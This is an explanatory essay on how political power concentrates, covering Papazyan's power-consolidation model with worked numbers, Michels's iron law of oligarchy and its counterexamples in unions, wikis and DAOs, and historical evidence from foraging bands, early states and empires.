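An earlier version of the paper, *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024), illustrates the players' decisions with *λ* = 2.5, a maximum of one unit of power and depreciation of 0.1 units per period. Building power at a rate *I* costs *I*², plus an extra cost for anyone with less than half a unit. The results below come from putting these numbers into Papazyan's stability conditions, a calculation he does not do himself.

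A player at the maximum must replace the 0.1 units that wear away in each period. The marginal cost of doing so, meaning the cost per unit of the last bit of power, is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Equality at full power therefore lasts if

2.5(*N* − 1)/*N*² > 0.2

The left side is 0.207 for eleven players and 0.191 for twelve, so at most eleven players can stay equal. A player at the maximum maintains its power only while its chance of winning is between about 8.8% and 91.2%. Each player's chance is 9.1% among eleven equal players, but 8.3% among twelve, which is too low.

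In a group of a hundred, about twelve players with no power are together as effective as one player with full power. The table shows what happens when different numbers of players hold full power and the rest hold none.

| Players with full power | Each one's chance of winning | Gain per extra unit | Worth the upkeep of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 0.244 | Yes |
| 2 | 10.0% | 0.224 | Yes |
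| 3 | 9.1% | 0.207 | Yes |
| 4 | 8.4% | 0.193 | No |

At most three players can therefore share power. Each of the others has a chance of about 1% or less, so a first step towards power would gain them about 0.02 per unit and lose them 0.5. They stay powerless even though they outnumber the rulers by more than thirty to one.

If there is no maximum on a player's power, up to eleven players can share power in a society of any size, because the powerless become negligible beside them and each ruler competes only with the other rulers. Papazyan's printed formula for the largest lasting oligarchy gives 24 with these numbers, but it does not follow from his stability condition, which gives 11. Without the maximum, a dictator would hold about 0.9 units of power with one subject, 2.8 with ninety-nine and 6.5 with a million.

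Doubling *λ* to 5 lets 23 players stay equal instead of 11. The effect of decisiveness depends on how equal the players already are, so this need not contradict Hirshleifer's result, in which decisive force destroys anarchy. Among equals, anyone who slackens loses more when contests are more decisive, so everyone keeps up, but a player who is already well ahead can pull away faster. Papazyan therefore thinks that a higher *λ* can help only societies that are already close to equality.

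### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model has a prize of fixed size. The average share is half a unit with two players but only a hundredth of a unit with a hundred, so most of the hundred lose interest. But control of a national budget is worth more in a larger country, and Papazyan himself cites evidence that output per person does not systematically rise or fall with population.

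In an appendix, he lets the prize vary with *N*. With the numbers above, equality at full power then lasts in a large society if the prize is worth at least slightly more than 0.08 units per person. If the prize stays at half a unit per person, as in the two-player game, a hundred players compete for 50 units. The gain from extra power under full equality is then about 1.24, six times the cost of upkeep. A dictatorship over the other ninety-nine would collapse, because each of them would gain about 1.1 per unit from a first step towards power, at a cost of 0.5.

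Papazyan considers his main result robust to this change, because the prize may have to grow very steeply where power is hard to maintain. The required growth can be steep, but it is still roughly proportional to population. If the prize grows in that proportion, equality depends on whether the prize per person is large enough to justify maintaining power, and a large population does not by itself undermine equality.

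The players are also short-sighted, since each lives for one period and ignores what happens to its successors. Papazyan acknowledges that if they are very patient, equality at full power becomes the only stable outcome. Building up power takes a limited time, but a patient player counts its benefits far into the future, so everyone builds up to the maximum. He regards this outcome as uninformative, but it reverses his main result. A president who cannot stand again may care little about the next decade, whereas ruling families, parties and large companies often plan further ahead. Foresight also makes dictatorship unstable in a bargaining model by Jee Seon Jeon and Ilwoo Hwang, *The Emergence and Persistence of Oligarchy* (2022), although two people can still end up ruling together.

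The players also cannot form alliances, which Papazyan leaves for later work. In the example, twelve players cannot stay equal. If they formed six pairs, each acting as one player with the same costs, the gain from extra power would be 0.35 and equality could last. Weaker players could also combine against a leader before it became too strong to stop, as states sometimes do when one threatens to dominate the rest.

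Because players can form alliances, it is also unclear what *N* is in a real country. The United States has hundreds of millions of people but two main parties, and Papazyan's definition of a player would allow *N* to be either number. His result is a warning about having many separate contenders, and a populous country may have only a few. But if people are grouped into a few blocs, somebody has to run each one, and power can concentrate inside it.

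Papazyan's claim that dictatorships survive at any size depends on lifting the maximum on power. If the maximum stays at one unit in the worked example, a dictator gives up too once the society has more than 127 members. Lifting it seems reasonable, since political power has no obvious ceiling. But the model also assumes that power never becomes harder to maintain as it grows. The opposite may well be true for an empire that has to garrison distant provinces and pay generals not to rebel, which would limit how much power any dictator could hold.

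### When nobody holds power

*The Economics of Power Consolidation* summarises its main result as showing that only dictatorships and small oligarchies are stable in large societies. But under the paper's own conditions, a state in which nobody holds any power is also stable if the gain from a first step towards power is no greater than the cost. In the worked example, this holds for any group of four or more. The 2024 version calls this state, in a sense, the "trivial case" of the model, and notes in a footnote that it may remain stable at any size.

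In this case, nobody keeps an army or a lobbying operation because nobody else does, and each person has an equal chance at the prize. This equality is hard to disturb. In a group of a hundred with the same numbers, one person would have to jump from no power to about 0.90 units before it was worth keeping. Anyone who acquired less would let it run down again. Large societies are safer than small ones in this respect, since in a group of a million the jump would have to be about 4.6 units, which is possible only if the maximum is lifted.

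If twelve exactly equal players all hold full power, they let it decline together until none of them has any. But this decline is slow, and small differences between them grow much faster, so one or a few would probably break away long before everyone was powerless. Societies that have never had powerful contenders therefore have a better chance of being in the powerless state than those whose contenders have just stopped being equal. That state also depends on the first step towards power taking a lot of resources, as in the example, where beginners need extra.

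### Which default the models support

Papazyan writes that power "generically" falls into few hands in large societies and that current trends towards oligarchy "will not self-correct", meaning that power usually concentrates unless someone takes countermeasures. His model supports this claim if the prize stays fixed, players are short-sighted and cannot join forces, and some of them already hold power. If any of these conditions changes, equality may last. The paper does not test the model against data from real countries, so it cannot establish how often the conditions hold.

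None of the models supports the claim that concentration is inevitable. Hirshleifer's anarchy can last indefinitely under the right conditions, and Papazyan rejects Michels's fatalism. Papazyan's game excludes outside intervention by definition, so it leaves open whether safeguards would work. He points out, however, that whoever intervenes to protect equality becomes another player with their own power to defend.

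The models best fit the remaining claim, that there are several stable outcomes and the starting point determines which one occurs. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, state and society can end in balance or with one dominating the other, depending on how far apart they begin. In the group of a hundred, rule by one, two or three players is stable, and so is having no rulers.

But this kind of stability offers limited reassurance, because the boundaries between outcomes can move. In the worked example, eleven equal contenders could recover from a small shock to any one contender's power. If one of them split into two full-strength rivals, however, full power would no longer be worth holding for any of the twelve, even though nobody had tried to seize power.

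## How organisations come to be run by a few of their members

People who are too weak to compete for power alone can combine into a party or a union, but somebody then has to run it. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels argued that whoever runs an organisation ends up ruling its members. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. The book's most famous line, "Who says organization, says oligarchy," also appears in a shortened version, *Oligarchy*.

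Papazyan's formal version of the law depends on the number of rivals, but Michels's explanation starts with delegation. A large organisation cannot settle everything in meetings, so its members hand the work to delegates. The delegates gain skills, information and control of communication that ordinary members lack. Most members stop taking part, and the delegates defend their posts because they now have careers to lose.

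Michels chose to study socialist parties and trade unions because they were committed to equality. If even they came under the control of a few leaders, he reasoned, other organisations surely would too. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), in which he was active from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

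### Michels's argument step by step

The argument begins with the practical limits of large meetings. An assembly of 1,000 people was hard to hold regularly, and in a crowd of 10,000 most people could not hear the speaker. Video calls have removed the need for a shared space, but a meeting in which 10,000 members each spoke for one minute would still last almost seven days without a break. Members can vote online without meeting, but somebody still has to draft the proposals and carry them out.

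Some delegation therefore seems unavoidable, but the same people need not do the work for years. Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot for one-year terms, and citizens' assemblies today choose their members by lot. Michels himself mentions early English unions that appointed delegates by lot or in rotation. Italian farm workers could all inspect their league's accounts, partly so that any of them could learn bookkeeping and take over the job.

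Such methods fell out of use as the work became harder. Union officials had to know the law, and members of parliament learned to word a motion so that a hostile majority would vote for it. Michels thought leaders drew most of their power from being indispensable. In 1864, for example, Ferdinand Lassalle, president of the General Association of German Workers, threatened to resign after a member proposed changing its rules, and the association expelled the member. Leaders also made colleagues they distrusted give up independent journals and write for papers the leadership controlled.

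Leaders' skills make them indispensable only if members cannot find those skills elsewhere. From 1906 the SPD ran a school in Berlin for future officials, and Michels expected it to widen the gap between leaders and members. Of 141 students, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as they finished, and 40 went back to manual work. Those 40 were potential replacements for the leaders, and Michels says such people were often discontented. Training can therefore weaken leaders' position as well as strengthen it, depending on whether outsiders can stand for office and reach the voters.

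Michels described participation in political parties as a pyramid. Enrolled members numbered between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters. Fewer people attended meetings regularly, fewer still were officials, and about half a dozen sat on the executive committee. He thought most members grumbled now and then but were glad to leave the work to others.

But members who stay at home can still have some control. Residents who never attend their housing association's meetings may all turn up when the committee proposes to double the fees, and a committee that expects this will keep the fees down. This works only if absent members hear about the proposal in time, which is why control of the party press matters so much.

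The best evidence that leaders defended their posts comes from the SPD's congresses. In many places, local leaders took turns as delegates. At the meeting that chose the delegate, a prominent member proposed whoever was next, and the others rarely objected or even noticed. So many delegates were party or union officials that critics spoke of "congresses of the party officials". When young socialists started their own movement, the party and the unions set up a committee to guide it, with four seats for the young socialists and eight for themselves.

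Leaders can also keep their posts by giving members what they want. Michels knew that rivals often forced leaders to do this, but he dismissed these concessions as tactical. For a member who wants the party to support a strike, it may not matter much whether the leaders who agree are sincere.

Contrary to what Michels expected, organisations do not always grow more cautious as they age. In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman studied local unions in California, some of which had returned to militant organising after years of routine. A crisis had usually brought in new leaders, some with experience in other protest movements, and the national union's headquarters had pushed for the change. Because the change did not come only from ordinary members, the study is better evidence that organisations need not grow conservative than that they can avoid being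 run by a few people.

The SPD may also have been a special case. Nettl (1965), in *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model*, describes it as a party with a mass following but no power. Its leaders could not become ministers, so they may have been more reluctant to give up party posts than leaders elsewhere. Michels noted that the Italian socialists often put young men in charge and the French used independent writers. Jacobin, though critical of Michels, still accepts that large parties have "at least a tendency" to come under the control of professional officials.

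### Whether the law can be tested

The sociologist Darcy Leach, in *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), objected that Michels neither defined oligarchy clearly nor explained what evidence would refute his law. Much of his book supports her criticism, because he interprets almost any behaviour by leaders or members as consistent with the law. He counts it as oligarchy when leaders overrule the members, and calls it a pretence when leaders follow them. When miners in the Ruhr went on strike in 1905 against their union leaders' wishes, Michels said they had wrongly assumed the leaders approved, because the leaders had threatened a strike for so long.

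Leach defined oligarchy more narrowly, as a system in which an entrenched minority without legitimate authority generally gets its way, even when the majority wants something else. An elected committee that makes most decisions with the members' consent is not an oligarchy by this definition. Michels's evidence about the SPD is therefore incomplete by the same definition. The rota for congress delegates shows that leaders avoided competing with one another, but he would also need to show that members wanted different delegates or policies and could not get them.

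### A union with two parties

The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman interviewed more than 400 of its members for *Union Democracy* (1956). The union had two parties, the Progressives and the Independents, and its members regularly voted sitting officers out. In most American unions at the time, one group held office for decades and its opponents had no organisation of their own.

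Lipset, Trow and Coleman agreed with Michels that organisations tend towards oligarchy, so they looked for what made this union different. Its local unions were older than the national union and guarded their independence, which gave the opposition bases that national officers could not easily shut down. The union's parties watched each other for misconduct and had strong reason to publicise it.

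Printers also earned good wages, and their officers did not earn much more. An officer who lost an election could go back to printing without losing much income or status, so he had less reason to try to keep the post. A former miner in the SPD, by contrast, might have had to go back down the mine if he lost his party salary.

Many printers worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and sports teams that the union's leaders did not run. They talked about union politics there, and some learned how to run an organisation. Members also had fairly similar backgrounds and interests, so neither of the union's two parties had much to fear from the other's victory.

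All these conditions occurred together in one union, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Lipset, Trow and Coleman's study is strong evidence that oligarchy is not inevitable, but they chose the union because it was exceptional, so the study cannot show how often organisations avoid oligarchy.

Computers later took over typesetting. In 1974 New York's newspaper printers accepted automation in return for lifetime jobs, and in 1986 the union's remaining members voted to merge into the much larger Communications Workers of America. The union's end is weak evidence for Michels's theory, because the printers' trade was disappearing. But it does suggest that democracy in an organisation can depend on conditions in an industry that its members do not control.

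### Wikis and their administrators

The organisations Michels studied needed offices, printing presses and paid staff. A wiki, a website that its readers can edit, needs almost none of these. It can have any number of administrators, who can delete pages and block other users, at no extra expense. If oligarchy came only from the practical difficulties of running a large organisation, wikis should mostly avoid it.

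Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (2014), tested this on wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom. They started with 76,473 wikis on subjects such as video games and television shows, and took the 1% with the most contributors. Removing those with faulty data left 683 wikis, with weekly records from as early as 2004 until April 2010. The median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators.

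As wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. Shaw and Hill estimate that, among wikis with the same age, activity and number of administrators, having twice as many contributors is associated with about 14% lower odds of an appointment in any given week. A wiki about Seattle appointed no administrators after late 2005, though its number of contributors kept growing until 2010.

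Administrators of larger wikis also did more of the editing on pages about rules and policy, and cancelled more edits by experienced contributors. To exclude vandals, Shaw and Hill counted only contributors with at least five accepted edits and no more than a quarter of their edits cancelled. The effects are small, as their coefficients imply that a doubling of contributors goes with about 2% more policy edits by administrators and 3% more cancellations. Shaw and Hill report much larger effects in the paper's text, which do not match their table, but they acknowledge that the changes amount to fractions of an edit per week.

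The wikis therefore moved in the direction that Michels predicted, but not very far. Cancelling an edit is only a rough sign that administrators and contributors want different things, since an administrator may be correcting a mistake. Unhappy contributors can also leave, and Wikia's licence lets them copy all the text and start a rival wiki, though they cannot take the readers with them.

Wikipedia itself may be an exception. Piotr Konieczny examined how its editors developed their policy on verifiable sources, and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. His case study can trace arguments that Shaw and Hill's statistics don't capture, but it covers only one very large and unusual wiki.

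### Voting power in decentralised autonomous organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is an online body whose members vote with tradable digital tokens, usually one vote per token. Many DAOs run financial services such as lending. A DAO's rules are computer programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. Anyone can check the votes, and in some DAOs the programs carry out members' decisions automatically, which reduces the need for officials.

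Power in DAOs is nevertheless very concentrated. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews several measurements. In a study of 342 DAOs, voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power. Average turnout was 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional companies, where large investment funds cast many of the votes. In another study, turnout in the most recent votes was only 1–2%. In 7.54% of 872 DAOs, insiders such as founders and developers had enough votes on average to decide alone.

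Turnout is low even though people can vote from home, which fits Michels's account of passive members. But his theory does not explain why a few voters dominate. They were given or bought a large share of the tokens, so they do not need special skills or control of a newspaper. Small holders also have little reason to study a proposal when a few large holders will decide it. DAOs are therefore better evidence that wealth can buy votes than that delegation produces oligarchy.

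Some DAOs have tried other voting rules, such as quadratic voting, in which a holder's votes equal the square root of the tokens they commit. Someone who commits 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, but if a hundred people commit 100 tokens each, they get ten votes each, or 1,000 in total. If accounts are anonymous, though, the large holder can divide the tokens among a hundred accounts and get 1,000 votes too. The rule therefore works only if somebody checks identities, which brings back the kind of trusted official that DAOs were supposed to do without.

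Under conviction voting, a vote gains weight the longer a holder leaves tokens committed to a proposal, which makes sudden takeovers harder. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough tokens to outvote everyone else in a DAO called Beanstalk, passed a proposal to take its funds, and repaid the loan almost at once. Balietti and colleagues put the theft at $182 million. Conviction voting would have given the borrowed tokens almost no weight, but it does not stop a large holder who is prepared to wait. It is unclear whether either rule has spread power much in practice.

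### When party leaders gain by sharing power

Besides being limited by rules, leaders sometimes have selfish reasons to share power. The political scientists Giovanna Invernizzi and Carlo Prato have modelled parties made up of factions that each decide how hard to campaign. As Costa explains in *Bending the Iron Law*, a summary for Bocconi University, a faction that will get nothing from victory has no reason to work for it. The strongest faction may therefore do better by sharing some posts and money with the others so that the party wins more elections.

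This simplified example of the trade-off uses numbers that are not from the paper. Suppose that winning an election is worth 10 units to a party, and that it has a 50% chance if only the leading faction campaigns and a 70% chance if a second faction helps. Helping takes effort that the second faction values at 0.5 units. If the leaders cannot tell whether it campaigned, they must promise it a quarter of the prize, or 2.5 units, because its effort adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The leaders then expect 0.7 × 7.5 = 5.25 units, compared with 5 if they share nothing.

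Invernizzi and Prato find four conditions that favour sharing, and the example illustrates three of them:

- The stakes are high, as in winner-takes-all elections. If victory were worth only 5 units, the second faction would need half the prize, and the leaders would do better to keep everything.
- The party is small. If the leading faction had a 70% chance by itself and help raised it to 90%, the leaders would expect 6.75 units from sharing and 7 from refusing.
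- Leaders can see who has campaigned. They could then pay the second faction only if it worked, and about 7% of the prize would be enough.

The remaining condition is that factions disagree about several issues. One faction can then control farm policy and another foreign policy, which gives both a reason to stay.

In this model, leaders share power with other factions rather than with ordinary members. If the factions' leaders answer only to one another, the party is still an oligarchy. The SPD's rota for congress delegates also shared power, so that local leaders did not have to compete. Power-sharing helps members more when the factions still compete for their votes, as the printers' parties did.

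### What makes the tendency stronger or weaker

Leaders are hardest to remove when nobody else can do their work, when they control what members hear and when they depend on their office for a living. Correcting only one of these may achieve little. Open accounts are not much use if nobody reads them, and DAOs publish far more about their decisions than the SPD did, yet few people vote in them. An organised opposition can do more, because it has a reason to read the accounts, candidates ready to take over and its own way of reaching members.

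The printers' union is a counterexample to the claim that oligarchy is inevitable, unless the claim allows more than a working lifetime for oligarchy to appear. The weaker claim, that organisations usually become oligarchies without countermeasures, has better support, because the SPD, most American unions and the average large wiki all moved in that direction. But the small effects in wikis suggest that the tendency can be weak where leaders have no salaries to protect and members can easily leave.

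It is also uncertain whether the printers' two parties should count as a countermeasure. Secret ballots and regular elections were deliberate safeguards that protected the parties. But the parties grew out of nineteenth-century secret societies, whose members helped one another get jobs and union offices, and out of the opposition to those societies.

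## What the historical record shows about bands, states and empires

Hunting bands have no paid offices or political parties, so a would-be ruler has little to rely on except his strength and reputation. Yet the other members still take trouble to restrain him. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the American anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers and many tribal farmers stay equal because they deliberately hold their leaders down. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the group combines to dominate the strong individual who would otherwise dominate it. Among wild chimpanzees, which Boehm had also studied, a strong male usually dominates the rest.

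### How bands restrain their leaders

Boehm collected reports on 48 small societies and found similar sanctions in many of them. People gossip about a man who gives orders, laugh at him or pretend not to hear. If he persists, they may depose him or move camp without him, and in some societies they have killed him.

The anthropologist Richard Lee experienced the mildest of these sanctions in the 1960s, when he bought a very large ox as a Christmas gift for the !Kung of the Kalahari. For days they told him it was a bag of bones. One man later explained that they belittle every hunter's meat because a young man who kills a lot of game starts to think of himself as a chief. Lee also recorded the killing of /Twi, a man who had killed several people. The men of the community shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died the women joined them in stabbing the body. A group that can kill its most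 dangerous member can presumably also kill a bully, although /Twi's neighbours killed him to stop him murdering people, not to stop him ruling them.

The rival explanation is that nomads stay equal because they cannot carry much property or store much food. Boehm replied that egalitarian behaviour occurs in so many different environments that people must be maintaining it on purpose. But the foragers of the Pacific Northwest Coast, who lived in permanent villages and stored dried salmon, had nobles and slaves. Disapproval of bossy people therefore does not seem to be enough to keep people equal once some families control a food store and the others cannot easily leave. Boehm limited his claim about prehistory to nomadic bands, and he acknowledged that the equality often applied more to men than to women.

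*Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999) dates human political equality to "thousands of generations" before the first hierarchical societies, but calls this a "major assumption". Recent foragers mostly live in deserts, forests and Arctic regions that farmers did not want, whereas Ice Age foragers also had rich coasts and river valleys. *Human Social Organization During the Late Pleistocene* (Singh and Glowacki, 2022) argues that some Ice Age foragers probably lived in large, settled and unequal groups. At Sunghir in Russia, about 34,000 years ago, mourners buried a man and two children with thousands of ivory beads. The beads took so much work to make that the children could not have earned them. A few rich graves cannot show how most people lived, and the rising sea has covered much of the Ice Age coastline, where settled foragers would most likely have lived.

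If Boehm is right, even small bands need countermeasures to stay equal. Their members share a rule against giving orders and punish people who break it, so they do more than a baron who only defends his own estate. Boehm's account supports the claim that power usually concentrates where nobody guards against it, and suggests that countermeasures can work for a very long time.

### Why people came under states

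*A Theory of the Origin of the State* (Robert Carneiro, 1970) defines a state as an independent political unit that covers many communities and has a central government able to tax, conscript and enforce laws. Carneiro dated the first state to about 4000 BC. He rejected the ideas that farmers agreed to form states for their own benefit and that farming automatically produced a surplus to support rulers. Amazonian farmers were able to produce a surplus of manioc, but they grew little more than they needed until European settlers wanted to buy it.

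His own explanation, circumscription theory, starts with war. In the Amazon basin, villages fought for revenge, women and prestige, and the losers could move and farm just as well elsewhere in the forest, so war scattered people and kept villages independent. In the valleys of coastal Peru, desert, mountains and sea surrounded a narrow strip of farmland. As villages multiplied, they ran short of easily farmed land and began to fight over it, even before they irrigated systematically. Terraces and irrigation later added fields, but not fast enough to meet the demand. Beaten villagers had nowhere to go, so they stayed and paid tribute. Victorious villages grew into chiefdoms, and the strongest chiefdom took the valley. Successful warriors became its officials and upper class.

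Both halves of this comparison, which is meant to explain why power concentrated in some places and not others, have problems. Carneiro used the Upper Xingu in Brazil as an example of scattered villages. In 2003 the archaeologist Michael Heckenberger and colleagues reported that large settlements with ditches and a network of roads existed there before the European conquest. The open forest that Carneiro knew may have been partly a result of epidemics. For the other half, Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, offer the New Guinea Highlands as a counterexample. People there farmed for five or six thousand years, crowded together and hemmed in by mountains and neighbours, yet apparently formed no chiefdoms or states.

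Zinkina and colleagues also compared the aims of war in 166 societies. The table gives the share of societies that fought for each aim.

| Levels of government above the village | Societies | To subjugate people or territory | To take land | To plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 1% | 18% | 58% |
| One | 43 | 12% | 44% | 72% |
| Two | 22 | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| Three | 18 | 61% | 39% | 44% |
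| Four | 11 | 82% | 27% | 27% |

They conclude that wars of conquest were more a result of centralised rule than its cause. The figures do not quite establish this, because a village that subjugates its neighbours gains a level of government and leaves the top row, which would then contain few conquerors even if Carneiro were right. The second row is harder for him to explain, since most chiefdoms with one level of government did not fight to subjugate anyone.

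Carneiro later proposed another route, in which villages in danger formed alliances and chose war leaders. In his account, the leaders gave back their powers when the fighting stopped, but kept a little more after each war, until one refused to give them back. This resembles Michels's account of delegation, with a war chief in place of a party official, and it could happen even where the losers of a war could flee.

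Growing populations may also have made leaders more useful. A band of 30 people contains 435 pairs, so everyone can know and watch everyone else. A town of 1,000 contains almost 500,000 pairs, too many for everyone to discuss matters together or easily agree that someone has gone too far. In his 2020 thesis *The evolutionary iron law of oligarchy*, Cedric Perret simulated groups that first benefit from influential leaders because decisions are reached faster, then suffer as the leaders bias those decisions in their own favour. The simulation shows that this sequence is possible, but it isn't evidence that it happened.

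Other writers stress which crops people grew. James C. Scott, in *Against the Grain* (2017), noted that wheat, barley and rice ripen above ground at a predictable time, so a tax collector can see the crop, measure it and take it to a granary. Manioc can stay in the ground for a year or more, and a tax collector would have to dig it up. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested this idea in *The Origin of the State* (2022) and found that hierarchy was more common where cereals yield much more than roots and tubers, whereas fertile land by itself made no clear difference. The Andes are a partial exception, because people there freeze-dried potatoes to store them, and the Inca state mostly taxed labour.

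Circumscription and taxable crops may have worked together. Both make subjects put up with a ruler because leaving would be worse. A farmer who leaves a valley loses the only good land nearby, and one whose barley is in the royal granary has nothing to eat if he leaves.

### Ten thousand years of house sizes

Archaeologists can rarely tell who gave orders in an excavated village, but they can measure its houses. For *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (2025), Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues compiled the floor areas of 47,019 dwellings at 1,173 sites and calculated a Gini coefficient for each site. They dated sites by the number of years since farming became common nearby, so that they could compare early farmers in Mexico with those in Iraq.

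Inequality rose little until well after farming became common. The average inequality coefficient was 0.22 at sites without farming and 0.25 during the first 1,500 years after farming became common. It rose to 0.33 over the next 1,500 years and to 0.37 at the latest sites. This delay makes it unlikely that a rich elite organised the change to farming. Part of the rise may come from comparing different places, since Mexico supplies many sites in the middle of the sequence but none of the latest ones, half of which are in western Asia.

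The most consistent predictor of inequality in house size was a site's place in a hierarchy of settlements, such as hamlets around a town and towns around a capital. Kohler and colleagues scored each site by adding its rank to the number of ranks in its region. Higher scores went with greater inequality on every continent they analysed separately and in every period after farming began. Settlements at the top typically had a Gini coefficient about 0.10 higher than those at the bottom. Small settlements outside any hierarchy stayed at about 0.25 even long after they took up farming.

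Inequality was also greater where people rode horses or other animals, and where land was scarcer than labour, so that people had to terrace, drain or irrigate it. It was lower where people smelted iron, perhaps because cheap iron tools increased poor farmers' harvests, or because cheap weapons let rulers raise mass armies whose soldiers could bargain for better treatment. Together, the factors and regional differences in the worldwide analysis account for about a third of the variation in inequality between sites.

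Kohler and colleagues suggest that when people moved to larger settlements, they lost the face-to-face ties through which villagers had shared food and restrained the ambitious. The rich could then keep getting richer, as in the yard-sale model. This is consistent with Boehm's theory, although we cannot tell from house sizes whether villagers had restrained anyone.

House size also measures wealth rather than political power. Centralised government was associated with more unequal house sizes in Europe, but not clearly worldwide, and during the first 1,500 years of farming it was associated with more equal ones. The sample over-represents regions where archaeologists have worked most, leaves out most nomads and often misses the housing of slaves.

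Inequality could also fall. After the collapse of Cahokia, a large town near present-day St Louis, houses in eastern North America generally became more equal until the European conquest. In Olynthos, a Greek city partly laid out on a grid, the coefficient was only 0.18 in the fourth century BC.

### Large settlements without obvious rulers

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow dispute the idea that large populations need rulers. They describe Ukrainian settlements from around 4000 BC, the largest of which covered more than 300 hectares. Its houses stood in large rings, and excavators have found no palace, royal tomb or central store. They also cite Teotihuacan in Mexico, which had perhaps 100,000 inhabitants. After about AD 300 its people stopped building giant pyramids and built comfortable apartment compounds for most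 of the population. Michael Smith and colleagues calculated in 2014 that the Gini coefficient of its housing was only 0.12.

Graeber and Wengrow also argue that people could create authority and then abolish it. Some peoples of the North American Plains appointed police for the summer buffalo hunt, who could whip anyone who scared off the herd. Their powers ended with the hunt, and different men might serve the next year. The police therefore had little chance to keep their powers the way Carneiro's war leaders did after an emergency.

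In *Digging for Utopia* (2021), a review of Graeber and Wengrow's book, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objected that they read too much into disputed evidence. Some archaeologists think that few people lived in the Ukrainian settlements all year round, which would make them closer to festival grounds than to cities. Teotihuacan's equal housing is also compatible with a strong ruler, who may have planned the apartments and told people to live in them. The city's earlier builders had sacrificed more than a hundred people under one pyramid. The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), accepted that early societies varied widely but argued that Graeber and Wengrow do not explain why hierarchical states eventually replaced nearly all the alternatives.

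These examples cast doubt on the claim that thousands of people cannot live together without a king, but they are weaker evidence of how often people managed it. The Ukrainian settlements lasted for centuries before their inhabitants left, for reasons archaeologists still debate.

### How often rival states stopped a conqueror

When there are several states, each has a reason to stop any other from conquering the rest. According to balance-of-power theory, they will arm themselves or form alliances against the strongest, so power stays divided even though no state values division for its own sake. Most of the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe.

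*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases from different places over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. In most of these systems one state came to dominate, as Assyria did in the Middle East, the Maurya dynasty in India and Rome around the Mediterranean.

States often failed to unite because each preferred to leave resistance to others. They also disagreed about who the main threat was, and found it hard to copy a rival's successful army or tax system. Balancing can also backfire, as it did during Rome's rise in the east, one of the cases in Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). Around 200 BC, several Greek states asked Rome for protection against the kings of Macedon and Syria. Rome defeated both kings and then dominated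 the states it had protected.

Eight cases cannot give a reliable failure rate, especially as some systems went through periods of both balance and dominance. But they rule out a strong version of balance-of-power theory, in which rivals nearly always stop a leader in time. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* reports the same verdict from its author's review essay on four books about the subject, while leaving room for a weaker version in which states that face a conqueror may well try to balance against it, even when they fail.

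Repeated attempts at conquest also favour dominance, because a single success ends the balance of power. If the chance of one state conquering the rest is 10% in any century, the chance that they all stay independent for a thousand years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But empires break up too. If an empire has a 20% chance of breaking up in any century, the system will be united about a third of the time in the long run. How often a region is united therefore depends on how easily empires form and how well they hold together, and the two ends of Eurasia differed greatly in both.

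### Why China reunited and Europe did not

In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered the last of its six main rivals and united China. Later dynasties collapsed, and the country sometimes stayed divided for centuries, but a new dynasty usually reunited most of it. Rome united the Mediterranean and much of western Europe, and after its western half fell in the fifth century, no later state united both regions again.

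Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) compares the concentration of power in Europe and East Asia by the share of each region's population living under its largest state. Rome at its height ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's population, and no later empire ruled much more than a fifth for long. In East Asia, the largest state usually ruled a large majority.

Scheidel gives several reasons for Europe's division. The kings who took over from Rome paid their soldiers in land, so taxation withered and local lords kept their own armed men. A powerful church answered to none of these kings. Mountains, peninsulas and islands made the continent hard to conquer. Western Europe was also far from the Eurasian steppe, whose mounted nomads repeatedly threatened northern China. The Chinese needed large armies to resist them, and several dynasties that united the country came from the northern frontier.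 Justinian, Charlemagne, the Habsburgs and Napoleon all failed to restore a Roman-sized empire in Europe, and he argues that only implausibly large changes to events would have let any of them succeed.

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, casts doubt on whether the steppe was necessary. They simulated states that fight their neighbours on a realistic map of Eurasia. Mountains and other obstacles were enough on their own to produce a united China and a divided Europe. The location of good farmland was also enough on its own, because northern China has one large fertile core and Europe has several smaller ones.

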